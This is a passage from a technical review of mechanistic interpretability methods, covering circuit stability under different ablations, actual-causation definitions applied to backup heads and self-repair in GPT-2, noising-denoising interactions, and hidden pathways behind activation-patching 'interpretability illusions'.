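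Méloux and colleagues then compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In one test, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a well-known case, the average index across pairs of these circuits was 0.67, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

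They also kept the prompts fixed and changed only the replacement, as in the four cases in the table. The overlaps follow from the sizes and similarities they report. The Llama models have about 1 billion parameters. Subject–verb agreement means choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun.

| Model and task | Edges with mean ablation | Edges with activation patching | Edges in both |
|---|---|---|---|
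| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Greater-Than | 28 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 24 | 25 | 24 |

In each case, the two circuits are identical or the smaller one lies within the larger. They differ most on Greater-Than, where the index is still 16/28, or 0.57. Circuits from two random redraws of the prompts for the same model and task had an average index of 0.33. The choice of replacement therefore changed the circuit less than redrawing the prompts did on average.

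The circuits differed more between two kinds of mean. On Greater-Than, averaging separately at each token position gave a circuit of 33 edges, only 14 of which were among the 28 from the ordinary mean. This supports the objection that "mean ablation" is an incomplete description. When Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, they found that the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2.

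These comparisons are more informative for GPT-2 small than for Llama 3.2 1B. The IOI circuits for GPT-2 small disagreed with the full model on about 11% of prompts, while those for Llama disagreed on about two thirds. When a circuit reproduces the model so poorly, it matters less whether another replacement would have produced the same circuit.

Some researchers have tried to make the search more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deletes random examples from the dataset, repeats the search many times and keeps a component only if it appears consistently. The method guarantees that a limited number of changes to the dataset won't change the decision about that component. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a search method whose circuits vary less between samples of 1,000 prompts, and finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits. This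 stability doesn't show that the replacement was appropriate, because a search that always replaces activations with zeros could make the same mistake every time.

Disagreement between ablations is also easy to overstate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested a result on subject–verb agreement with resample, zero and mean ablation. The result held only under resample ablation, but direct comparisons between the ablations found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests. A result can be significant under one ablation and not under another even when the two don't differ significantly. Zero ablation had also reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 33% and 51%, which left little to measure.

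The same study found that circuits that look different can share an essential core. It searched for circuits under five input conditions and kept only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five. The resulting cores contained 28 to 367 edges and, on average, performed about as well as the circuits found for each condition. Much of the variation between circuits may therefore be in edges that contribute little.

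Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, including seven types of ablation. Only 7,561 combinations met a threshold he had set in advance and produced a circuit. He summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and where in the network most of it lay. The most common statement, at 41%, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next, at 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

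Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. When both used the same ablation, they still differed 70.1% of the time. The figure fell further, to 59.4%, when they used the same evaluation measure, such as the logit difference. If using a different ablation simply meant asking a different question, one would expect much more agreement among searches that used the same ablation.

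However, much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The search could return from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 18% of all pairs matched a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. Such a pair can have a Jaccard index of at most 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen circuits.

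The figure of 70.1% may also understate how much researchers could gain by agreeing on a replacement. Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) to the interaction between the type of ablation and the corrupted prompts that supply its values. A benchmark that specifies only "mean ablation" or "resample ablation" leaves those prompts free to vary. If researchers fixed both the type and the prompts, circuit sizes would probably vary much less, and the statements might agree more often.

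## Backup components and the actual cause of an output

A circuit describes what the parts of a network usually do across many prompts. To explain one particular answer, a researcher needs to know what made the network write "John" this time. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, as in the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer.

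The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Ablating one component on one prompt applies the test to a network. The test fails if the network has a backup component that produces the same output when the first is ablated.

Suppose head A copies the right name to the output, and a later head B does the same job only when A is silent. A value of 1 means that a head copies the name, and 0 means that it is silent. On the clean prompt,

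A := 1

B := 1 − A

and the answer is "John" if either head is 1. So A is 1, B is 0 and the network answers "John". If the researcher silences A, B switches on and the answer is still "John". Silencing B changes nothing either, because B was already silent. By the but-for test neither head caused the answer, even though A produced it.

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a drink while a second assassin stands ready to poison it if the first does not. The first assassin's poison kills the victim, but the victim would have died even without it, because the second assassin would have poisoned the drink.

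Lewis dealt with such cases by looking for a chain of dependences. The vector that A adds to the residual stream depends on A, and the answer depends on that vector, provided we delete it only after B has read the stream. But Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that such chains can mislead. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder didn't save the hiker's life, even though the hiker's survival depends on ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder.

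### Holding the backup at its actual value

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- There is another value x′, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while everything in W kept its actual value.
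- If X consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

To test head A against the second condition, we put B in the set W and hold it at its actual value of 0. If we then silence A, neither head copies the name and the answer is no longer "John", so A is a cause. B's silence is not a cause, because switching B on would leave the answer unchanged whether or not we held A fixed.

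The earlier versions also let us set the other variables to values they did not actually have, within limits. Halpern describes a case that the 2001 version gets wrong. One man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't fire it, and a third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun. If the second man had fired and the third had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on the first man loading the gun, so the 2001 version counts the loading as a cause.

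Researchers can make a similar mistake when they ablate one component to expose another. If they silence A and find that the answer now depends on B, they have learned what B can do, but B still played no part in producing the original answer.

Halpern's test for A uses a state in which both heads are inactive. This state is off-distribution because every natural input activates exactly one of them, although each head's value in it occurs on some natural inputs. The network outputs "John" in both natural states, so comparing only those states can't show that A caused the output.

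### Whether the altered state is normal enough

Halpern and Hitchcock add a requirement that appears to exclude such states. They want to explain why people judge some cases differently that have the same equations. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as a forest burns if lightning strikes or someone drops a match. When both lightning strikes and someone drops a match, people readily call each a cause of the fire. Most don't call the antidote a cause of survival, because it would have mattered only if there had been poison.

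Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank complete states by how normal they are. One state is more normal than another if at least one variable takes a more typical value in it and none takes a less typical one. If each state is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are usually incomparable. An altered state can show that X is a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual state, which rules out incomparable states too.

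"Normal" here can refer to statistical frequency, moral rules, laws, company policies or the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock leave the choice to whoever applies the definition, and expect that person to defend it. They also assume that variables typically obey the model's equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

If normality means frequency, the requirement disqualifies A, because the state with both heads silent never occurs while the actual state is common. Silence could instead be treated as a head's default, as some philosophers treat a system's starting state. A's value is then more typical in the altered state, but B's silence violates its equation, since B should activate when A is silent. The two states are arguably incomparable in normality, so A still fails the requirement.

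The first assassin fares better, at least under the 2005 definition that Halpern and Hitchcock use. Their model includes a variable R for whether the backup is ready:

B := (1 − A) × R

The 2005 definition lets us suppose that the backup was not ready. If the first assassin also does nothing, nobody poisons the drink and every other equation holds. This situation is more normal than the actual poisoning, so the first assassin counts as a cause.

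Head B might have a similar switch that is on only when a name should come next. On other text both heads are inactive, so their joint inactivity is natural, and A is a cause by the 2005 definition. But under Halpern's 2015 definition, we can't turn the switch off, because it was on in the actual run. Whether A counts as a cause therefore depends on which version of the definition we use and which variables we include.

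Frequency also doesn't separate good verdicts from bad ones. Halpern considers an assassin who adds poison only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison to counter. Halpern appeals to normality to reject the altered state, in which there is poison but no antidote, because it contradicts the story.

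A network could work the same way. Suppose head C adds 1 to the logit difference, a later head D subtracts 1 whenever C is active, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. The logit difference is 0.5 whether C is active or silenced, as long as D can respond. But if we hold D at its actual value, silencing C gives −0.5, and the wrong name gets the higher logit. C therefore counts as a cause of the right answer under the definition, although it made no difference overall.

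The equations for C and D have the same structure as those for A and B. Both tests use a state that never occurs, in which a later head fails to respond to an earlier one. A rule based only on frequency must therefore count both A and C as causes, or neither.

Halpern and Hitchcock also let normality affect only what we call a cause, which they see as a way of assigning responsibility after the event. The equations alone determine which counterfactuals are true. Even if rarity disqualified A as a cause, the answer would still depend on A when B is held silent. A researcher studying the mechanism needs to know that, so a frequency requirement seems too strict for this purpose.

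### Two components that are each sufficient

Mueller distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes act at the same time. In an OR circuit, for example, heads A and B are both active on the clean prompt and either is enough to produce the output, so noising one at a time identifies neither as a cause.

Holding B at its actual value doesn't help here, because that value is now 1. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two heads together are a cause, and each head alone is only part of that cause. Earlier versions of the definition count each head as a cause.

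The verdict can also depend on the size of each contribution. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80 kg, only the first company is. If it takes 50 kg, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are.

The same would be true of two heads that add 1 and 0.6 to the score of the right name, with the rival name's lead playing the role of the lethal dose. But researchers usually measure the logit difference, which shows both contributions whatever the size of the lead. Mueller makes this point about language models in general, writing in 2024 that effects usually add up and that he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large model.

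Ablation can still miss a component's contribution if later layers saturate. Suppose two heads each contribute 1 and the next layer caps their sum at 1. Removing either head alone leaves the capped sum at 1, so neither has a measured effect. Researchers also turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no verdicts when they keep only the components whose effects exceed some cut-off.

Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off, as denoising does, and testing groups of components. He adds that in a case of preemption, plain ablation finds the active component and misses only the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially. Suppose the active component, A, contributes 3 to the logit difference. If the backup, B, restores 2 when A is ablated, the logit difference falls by 1. If B restores all 3, the logit difference doesn't change, and the researcher misses both components.

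### Self-repair in language models

In self-repair, later parts of a network make up for an ablation. Wang and colleagues found an early example in GPT-2 small. After ablating the name mover heads, they identified eight backup heads that still affected the logit difference.

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a similar response, which they called the Hydra effect. Khemais (2026) recounts in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that McGrath's group ablated an attention layer in a language model and found that later layers changed their behaviour to compensate. The measured effect can then be much smaller than the layer's contribution, because later layers have already made up for part of the loss. Khemais also cites a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues, who found in nine models that dormant backup components distort importance scores.

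A small ablation effect doesn't prove that another component compensated for the loss. Khemais shows that patching and removal can disagree even when no component responds to the change. Patching moves the output by the difference between a component's contributions on the two prompts, whereas removal moves it by the size of the contribution on the current prompt.

For example, suppose two heads each contribute −1 on one prompt and 1.5 on another, and the sign of their sum determines the answer. On the first prompt the sum is −2. Patching either head from the second prompt gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and reverses the answer, while removing either head gives −1 and leaves the answer unchanged. Each head therefore looks decisive under patching and dispensable under removal, but neither head's contribution changes when the other is altered. To establish self-repair, researchers have to show that another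 component's behaviour or effect changes after the ablation.

### The interaction effect in a noising result

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. With M again as the component, four runs give four values of the output measure:

- Y(a), the clean run
- Y(a′), the corrupted run
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with the component noised
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with the component denoised

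The noising effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). The denoising effect is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), which they call the pure indirect effect because everything that bypasses the component stays at its corrupted value. The noising effect is the sum of the pure effect and an interaction effect:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The component has more effect in the clean network than in the corrupted one if the interaction is positive, and less if it is negative.

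The table applies this to head A in four small circuits. The first contains the invented head whose contribution adds to the rest. In the AND and OR circuits, A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the backup circuit, B is ready only on the clean prompt, so both heads are inactive on the corrupted one.

| Circuit | Clean | Corrupted | A noised | A denoised | Noising effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
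|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A with backup B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last two rows are identical, so the interaction can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, but Halpern's test can. If we hold B at its actual value and silence A, the OR circuit, where B was active, still produces the answer, but the backup circuit, where B was silent, does not.

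Denoising detects A in both circuits without freezing B, but it shows only that A would be enough to produce the answer in the corrupted run, not that A produced it in the clean run.

The size of the interaction depends partly on how different the two prompts are. Suppose the output is m × b, where m comes from the component and b from everything that bypasses it. On the clean prompt, m is 3 and b is 2. On the corrupted prompt, both are 1. The output is then 6 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run, 2 in the clean run with the corrupted m, and 3 in the corrupted run with the clean m. The noising effect is 6 − 2 = 4 and the pure effect is 3 − 1 = 2. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 2, which equals the change in m times the change in b, or 2 × 1.

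Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version, where the interaction equals the product of these two changes and the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the two effects simply add. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries information past the component and later layers are usually curved, so we should expect some interaction.

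Artificial test networks can hide this. Of 129 small transformers compiled from programs with Tracr, 99 had practically no interaction for any component. Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the components' effects mostly add up. A method that works on such networks may therefore fail on trained ones.

### How large the interactions are in GPT-2

If interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank components in almost the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's attention heads both ways and calculating the correlation between the two rankings.

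| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap roles | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The year changes | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
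| Greater-Than | The year changes | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The proposed explanation for the pattern is how similar the two prompts are. The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the best evidence for this, because only the corrupted prompt differs between them. The lowest correlations may overstate the practical problem, since many heads have effects close to zero and the order of those heads may be mostly noise.

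But the two methods also give different results for important heads. The next table shows average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, where each corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. Ranks run from the most helpful of the 144 heads to the most harmful.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
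|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9 in layer 9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but its interaction cancels almost all of that effect. A researcher who used only noising would rank eleven heads above it. Noising the other name mover in the table raises the logit difference, which makes that head look harmful.

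The backup heads appear to do little to make up for the loss of head 9 in layer 9. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring cross-interactions, which show how much ablating one head increases another head's noising effect. The largest cross-interaction between head 9 and any of the eight backup heads was 0.146, which is small compared with an interaction of −2.281.

The negative name mover in layer 10 seems to matter more than the backup heads. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, this head's effect changed from −1.249 to 0.27, so it no longer lowered the score of the right name. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from this change rather than from backup heads raising the score. Either way, the but-for test underestimates the name movers' effect, because removing them changes what later heads do.

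Some of the backup heads hardly respond to the ablation. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight as behaving like name movers, and three of those had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effect after the ablation, so a head could qualify without having changed. Other backup heads did respond, with the effect of head 2 in layer 10 rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of head 2 in layer 11 from −0.36 to 0.24.

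All these figures are averages, which are a weak guide to the cause of one answer. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the pure effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its average. The noising effect of head 9 in layer 9 averages 0.294, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, so noising this head probably raised the logit difference on many individual prompts.

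### Ablating groups of components

Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit together, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit push the output towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is ablated. Noising them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raised it by 1.08 in the second, which gives a cross-interaction of −2.52. Adding this to the drops from noising the circuit alone (4.75) and the outside heads alone (1.44) gives a total drop of 3.67, which matches the measured drop apart from rounding.

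If the clean logit difference is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, noising all the heads reduces it to about −0.1, so the model favours neither name. Noising only the circuit reduces it to about −1.2, which favours the wrong name, plausibly because the circuit and the other heads then carry information from different prompts. Noising every head removes most of this conflict, although the original tokens still enter the residual stream. If this explanation is right, the larger drop from noising only the circuit is partly spoofing and overstates the circuit's contribution.

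Joint ablation can also expose partial redundancy. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect. The excess was similar, at 0.194, when the replacement values came from matched prompts instead of averages, so it probably isn't an artefact of mean ablation.

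This is weaker than overdetermination in Mueller's sense, because each MLP still has a visible effect by itself.

### Keeping the interaction as a diagnostic

Ranking components by their pure effects, without the interaction, would put the name movers at the top but miss other parts of the IOI mechanism. Nine heads detect that a name has occurred before or pass that information on. Noising places all nine among the top 26 heads, while the pure effect places only one there, at rank 19. Restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run has little effect because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect and the later heads that use the signal are still in their corrupted state.

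Another response would be to test every combination of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, few enough to test, but about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider an exact search impractical for larger models.

They therefore recommend reporting the interaction alongside the component's effect, as epidemiologists do. A large interaction shows that the effect depends heavily on the state of the rest of the network, and its sign gives a first indication of how. In the IOI circuit, most name movers and similar backup heads have negative interactions, while the heads that detect repetition have positive ones. Researchers can use these patterns to decide which groups to ablate together.

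The sign of an interaction alone doesn't identify its mechanism. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with the S-inhibition heads, but for different reasons. Ablating an S-inhibition head makes the repetition detectors less useful, because the network can no longer fully use their signal. It also makes the negative name movers less harmful. For example, without head 6 in layer 8, the effect of the negative name mover in the table shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62.

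A small interaction isn't always reassuring either. When the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, interactions nearly vanish and the two rankings almost agree. But both prompts then contain a repeated name, so patching reveals little about how the network detects repetition. None of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, although one of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

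A large interaction can also come from the altered state itself. In the two-number network, noising the second number changes the output from 1 to 5, and denoising it changes the output from −1 to 0. The noising effect is −4, the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is −5. The whole interaction comes from the ReLU, which returns 0 on both natural inputs. We can't tell from the value −5 alone whether the interaction reflects a dependence that the unaltered network uses.

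## Interventions that succeed through hidden pathways

In the two-number network, patching h2 produced an output of 5, far from anything the network returns on a natural input, so a researcher would probably notice the problem. A patch is more misleading when it produces the answer the researcher predicted, but through a computation the network never uses on natural inputs. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues call such a computation a hidden pathway. It can be a neuron, a direction or a group of components that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention.

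### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some changes to an activation can't open a hidden pathway because later layers ignore them. Let ψ be the computation that follows the patched site and X a set of states. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as every change v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

They regard a divergence in this null-space as harmless for claims about ψ as a whole. Suppose a later layer computes h1 − h2. Adding 3 to both h1 and h2 changes the state from (2, 1) to (5, 4), but the difference is still 1.

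The same change can be harmful for a narrower claim, such as one about how much h1 contributes to the result. That contribution was 2 before the change and is 5 after it. Some experiments create the divergence deliberately, because the only way to confirm that a direction has no effect is to move the activation along it.

A divergence can also be harmless when the layer is not linear. Suppose the later layers use h1 in full but only the sign of h2, and the natural states are (2, 2) and (9, 9). Patching h2 from the first state into the second gives (9, 2), which never occurs naturally, but the output is the same as for (9, 9) because h2 is still positive.

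Pernicious divergences activate hidden pathways or cause dormant changes, which appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues don't offer a general rule for telling harmless divergences from pernicious ones. They argue that no one could list all the harmless divergences without first deciding which claims matter.

### A decision flipped by a silent neuron

Their main example is a small network that reads four numbers, h1 to h4, and computes three units:

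u1 = ReLU(0.75 × h1 + 0.25 × h2 + 0.5 × h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is u1 + u2 + u3, and the network assigns the input to class A if the score is above 0. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to a B state to turn it into an A state.

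| State | h1 to h4 | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the decision to A in both cases, and the scores of 0.5 and 0.25 are the same two values that natural A states receive. A researcher who looked only at outputs would miss that in case 1 the whole score comes from u3, which is 0 on all four natural states.

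Grant and colleagues then test whether the effect depends on the divergence by projecting the patched states onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. In this example, the hull is the straight line between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). After the projection, u3 is inactive and the decision is no longer A. They take this as confirmation that the patch worked through divergence rather than through a mechanism the network normally uses.

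They are right about case 1, but the projection is poor evidence for it. Both patched states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A. All three units are 0 there, so the network doesn't assign the average A state to class A either. That average happens to be the only point on the line with a score of 0. At (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), for example, u1 is 0.05 and the network answers A.

The test therefore also erases the effect in case 2, where the patch activated only u1, a unit that natural A states use. Case 2 isn't entirely normal, since u1 is active only because h4 is 0.5 and no natural A state has a positive h4. But the projection doesn't distinguish between a familiar unit with unusual inputs and a previously silent unit. The convex hull also contains averages that no input produces, so projection can still leave a state outside the natural distribution.

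### Effects that appear only in other contexts

The patched state from case 1 can also behave normally in one setting and abnormally in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a number c, which stands for the rest of the context, and three output scores:

A = u1 + u2 + 0.5 × u3

B = 0.25

C = u3 + c − 1

The network outputs whichever of A, B and C has the highest score, and A wins ties with B or C. In the patched state, u3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A, as intended, if c is at most 0.75, and C if c is higher.

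Natural states lead to C less easily, because u3 is 0 in them and C's score is therefore c − 1, which exceeds B's 0.25 only when c is above 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts where c was below 0.75 would see only a switch from B to A and miss the side effect. Grant and colleagues recommend trying interventions in varied contexts, although they accept that nobody can test every context.

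### A direction that varies and a direction that acts

A hidden pathway doesn't need a ReLU. Makelov and colleagues show that one can arise in a purely linear network when a researcher patches along a direction instead of replacing a whole activation. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers

h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x. They call h1 causally disconnected, because it varies with the input but the output ignores it. They call h2 dormant, because it would affect the output but is always 0. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

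Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0) / √2, which combines h1 and h2 and leaves out h3. Suppose the network runs on the input 1, and the researcher patches along v from a run on the input 5. The projections on v are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Their difference times v is (2, 2, 0), so the patched state is

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has made the network behave exactly as if the input had been 5, although it left h3 at 1. Patching h1 alone would have changed the state but not the output, and patching h2 alone would have changed nothing, because h2 is 0 on both inputs. Along v, the variation in h1 sets the size of the shift, and h2 turns the shift into an effect.

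The effect is largest when v contains equal parts of both directions. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the shift along the dormant direction is the difference in h1 times cos α sin α, a factor that reaches its maximum of one half at α = 45°. A search that rewards effects on the output, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), can therefore favor such mixtures.

Whether the patch is pernicious again depends on the claim. Natural states have the form (x, 0, x), so patching h3 also leaves the natural distribution, giving (1, 0, 5). The natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). The h3 patch differs from it by (−4, 0, 0), and the patch along v differs from it by (−2, 2, −4). The output weights map both differences to 0, so both divergences are harmless for a claim about the output alone. But if the claim is that h1 and h2 jointly carry the input to the output, patching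 along v is pernicious, because h2 is 0 in every natural run and contributes nothing to the output.

### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use this signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

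An MLP can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer expands the residual stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 neuron activations, then multiplies these by an output matrix to get 768 numbers again. At least 2,304 perpendicular directions in the space of neuron activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

The researchers used DAS to learn one direction for name position in these neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on prompts whose names, objects, places and sentence template had not appeared in training. They then split each direction into a connected part and a disconnected part, which later computation does not use, and patched along each part separately. Every direction in the residual stream is read by some later component, so there they counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers do not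 use it to compute where to attend.

| What the patch replaces | Average drop in logit difference | Prompts on which the model switches to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
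| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The learned MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part, even though that part has no effect by itself. Replacing the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual direction passes the same tests. It keeps about nine tenths of its effect without the disconnected part, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

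Makelov and colleagues also measured how the patch changes the MLP's output along that sensitive direction. In normal runs the output hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends strongly on that order. They therefore call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion and advise researchers to search in the residual stream, which everything written at a token has to pass through.

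Using 100 directions instead of one increased the drop in logit difference only to 62%, and the model switched names on 13% of prompts. This suggests that the single-direction result was not mainly due to one direction being too narrow to capture how the MLP represents position.

### Factual recall and model editing

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-2 XL recalled facts. For a pair of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they learned a direction in one MLP's activations along which patching made the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part of this direction, and replacing the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

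ROME, a method developed by Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by making a small correction to one MLP's output matrix. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, which hidden pathways may also explain. Makelov and colleagues constructed interventions along a single direction that closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. They measured success by how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. Without the disconnected part, every intervention scored below 0.001.

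An edit can succeed through a hidden pathway, so its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. Using a hidden pathway doesn't make it a bad edit, since editing is meant to change the model.

### Whether these directions are illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the examples show how networks represent information, and that a good method should be able to find such structure.

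Their central argument is that inputs make activations vary in many directions, and nothing requires this variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. An accurate description of how a network represents something will therefore usually have a disconnected part. Replacing a whole component, which nobody objects to, also inserts values with such a part.

Wu and colleagues support this with the linear network in which Makelov and colleagues present h3 as the faithful direction. The h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch along the connected part alone from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so h3 would count as an illusion too.

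The 20% comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45, although the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. With the connected part rescaled to (0, 2, 1) / √5, the projections differ by 4/√5 and the output weights multiply a shift along this direction by √5, so the output is 1 + 4 = 5. Rescaling therefore restores the full effect, whereas Wu and colleagues state that it would weaken the effect further.

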